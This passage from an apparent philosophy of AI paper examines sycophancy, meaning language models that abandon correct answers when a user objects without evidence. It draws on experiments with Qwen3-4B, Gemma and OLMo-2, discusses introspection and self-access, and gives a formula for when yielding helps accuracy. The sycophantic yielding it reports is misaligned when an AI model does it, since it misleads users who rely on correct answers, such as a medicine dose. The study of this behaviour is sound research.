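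Most of what Kumaran and colleagues found looks like a failure of disposition. When the model received no advice and could not see its first answer, its confidence closely matched its accuracy after a standard correction for overconfidence. The model was also less likely to change answers it was more confident in, so information about its likely accuracy affected its choices. But it gave opposing advice too much weight, even when told that the adviser was no better than chance.

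*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence from statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. Researchers gave models a student's correct solution with a message from the student claiming it was wrong. Some models rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. Models differed more in how well they resisted this pressure than in how well they solved the problems.

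Solving a problem once does not prove that a model knows the answer, so some of these failures could still be failures of access. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter test that counts only questions a model still answers correctly when the options are swapped. This is closer to the safety requirement on knowledge because it excludes answers that could easily have been wrong, though it would still admit a consistent guess.

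Lee's experiments contain evidence of both kinds of failure. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had been at least 90 percent confident in. This suggests a bad disposition, although a model that is 90 percent confident may still have some reason to reconsider. In a separate test with short replies, Lee instructed the same model not to change its answer without a reason. It still abandoned 7.3 percent of its right answers, compared with 7.9 percent without the instruction, so stating the norm was not enough to make the model follow it.

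Lack of access limited Lee's attempt to correct the model's disposition from outside. He found a pattern of activations that made Qwen3-4B keep its answers, and added it only when a separate estimate indicated that the answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. When he used the correct answers to decide when to add the pattern, accuracy rose by 6.9 points. The estimates scored 0.81 on a measure of how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the possible gain depended on better information about which answers were right. For Qwen3-8B, a larger model of the same family, even perfect information added only 1.5 points, so poor access was not the only obstacle.

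Agolli's distinctions complicate the contrast between access and disposition. A system may *contain* information, meaning that an outsider could recover it from the system's internal states. It may *use* that information when it keeps or drops a conclusion. The information may also be *available* to the part of the system that assesses whether its conclusions are justified. A model could use signs that its reasoning was sound without being able to report them or take them into account in its self-assessment.

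Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can normally have a disposition to yield to accurate warnings and resist misleading ones, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect. Agolli argues that the process by which an AI agent keeps its conclusions may be sensitive to such errors, even if the agent's self-assessment cannot draw on that sensitivity. If so, a model with poor self-access could still comply with a dispositional norm, perhaps even by keeping an answer that it judged unjustified.

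### Route, systematic error and rechecking

People and models may differ in how they come to know their own states, as well as in the size of their margins. A person who feels cold can know it without consulting a theory about people, whereas Song and colleagues found that models judged their own probabilities no better than those of very similar models. Philosophers disagree about what counts as introspection in a machine. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects accounts on which a system introspects whenever it represents its own states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that models may have real introspective abilities and could even surpass people.

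Disagreement norms do not depend on which side is right, because none of them specifies how an agent must learn about itself. For example, someone who learns from her test results that she is bad at long division can use this knowledge in a dispute about a bill. But how an agent learns about itself does affect who should apply the norm. If a model judges its answer using only information that outsiders also have, the user or a separate program may be able to decide just as well whether the model should yield.

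**Systematic errors** are another apparent difference. Ignorance near a boundary need not involve any error, whereas Gemma's errors under opposing advice mostly went in one direction. A consistent bias could mislead every user who argues with the same model. But people have consistent biases too, like Jamie, who takes neutral expressions for flirtation. A consistent error is also easier to correct than a random one. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, someone can subtract two degrees. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar correction when they rescaled the model's overconfident probabilities. Rescaling cannot correct a model's reports, however, if they bear no relation to the state they describe.

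People can also recheck their work. Ben can add up the bill again and find his mistake, but a model that has to answer at once cannot. Lee's results suggest that this difference depends partly on how the model is used, since Qwen3-4B corrected far more of its wrong answers when it was allowed to reason before answering. Agolli thinks a negative self-assessment can be a good reason to check a conclusion without being a sufficient reason to drop it.

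More reasoning is unlikely to help as much with the date of the Suez Canal, which a model mostly has to remember. The model could sensibly look the date up, as a person might, but that would give it new evidence rather than self-access.

### Why the limit favours neither yielding nor holding firm

A model cannot always tell whether its own answer or a user's objection is well grounded. This ignorance alone cannot justify either yielding or holding firm, because one could equally infer that the model should yield in case its answer is wrong or hold firm in case the objection is.

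If the model always yields when it cannot tell, it will give up some good answers, but if it always holds firm, it will keep some bad ones. The better policy depends on how common each kind of case is and how much harm each mistake does. A user settling a pub quiz may not mind if the model wavers, but one about to take a medicine may be harmed if it abandons the correct dose or insists on a wrong one.

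Lee's attempts to make Qwen3-4B more steadfast illustrate the trade-off. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the strongest version of the added pattern cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero. But it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and accuracy stayed the same. The model became more stubborn but no better at judging when to keep its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates abandoning a correct answer under pressure without evidence from correcting a wrong one when the user supplies relevant evidence.

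Lee also gives a formula for when an empty objection helps on balance. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model first answers correctly, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is then:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The objection raises accuracy exactly when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). This condition is only arithmetic, but it identifies what researchers need to measure. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-4B first answered 85.9 percent correctly, below its threshold of 93.2 percent, so the objection raised its accuracy. OLMo-2 7B first answered 76.6 percent of the same questions correctly, above its threshold of 74.2 percent. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points after the objection, though a loss this small could be chance. The same objection helped one model and may have hurt the other, although neither has transparent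 access to its own grounds.
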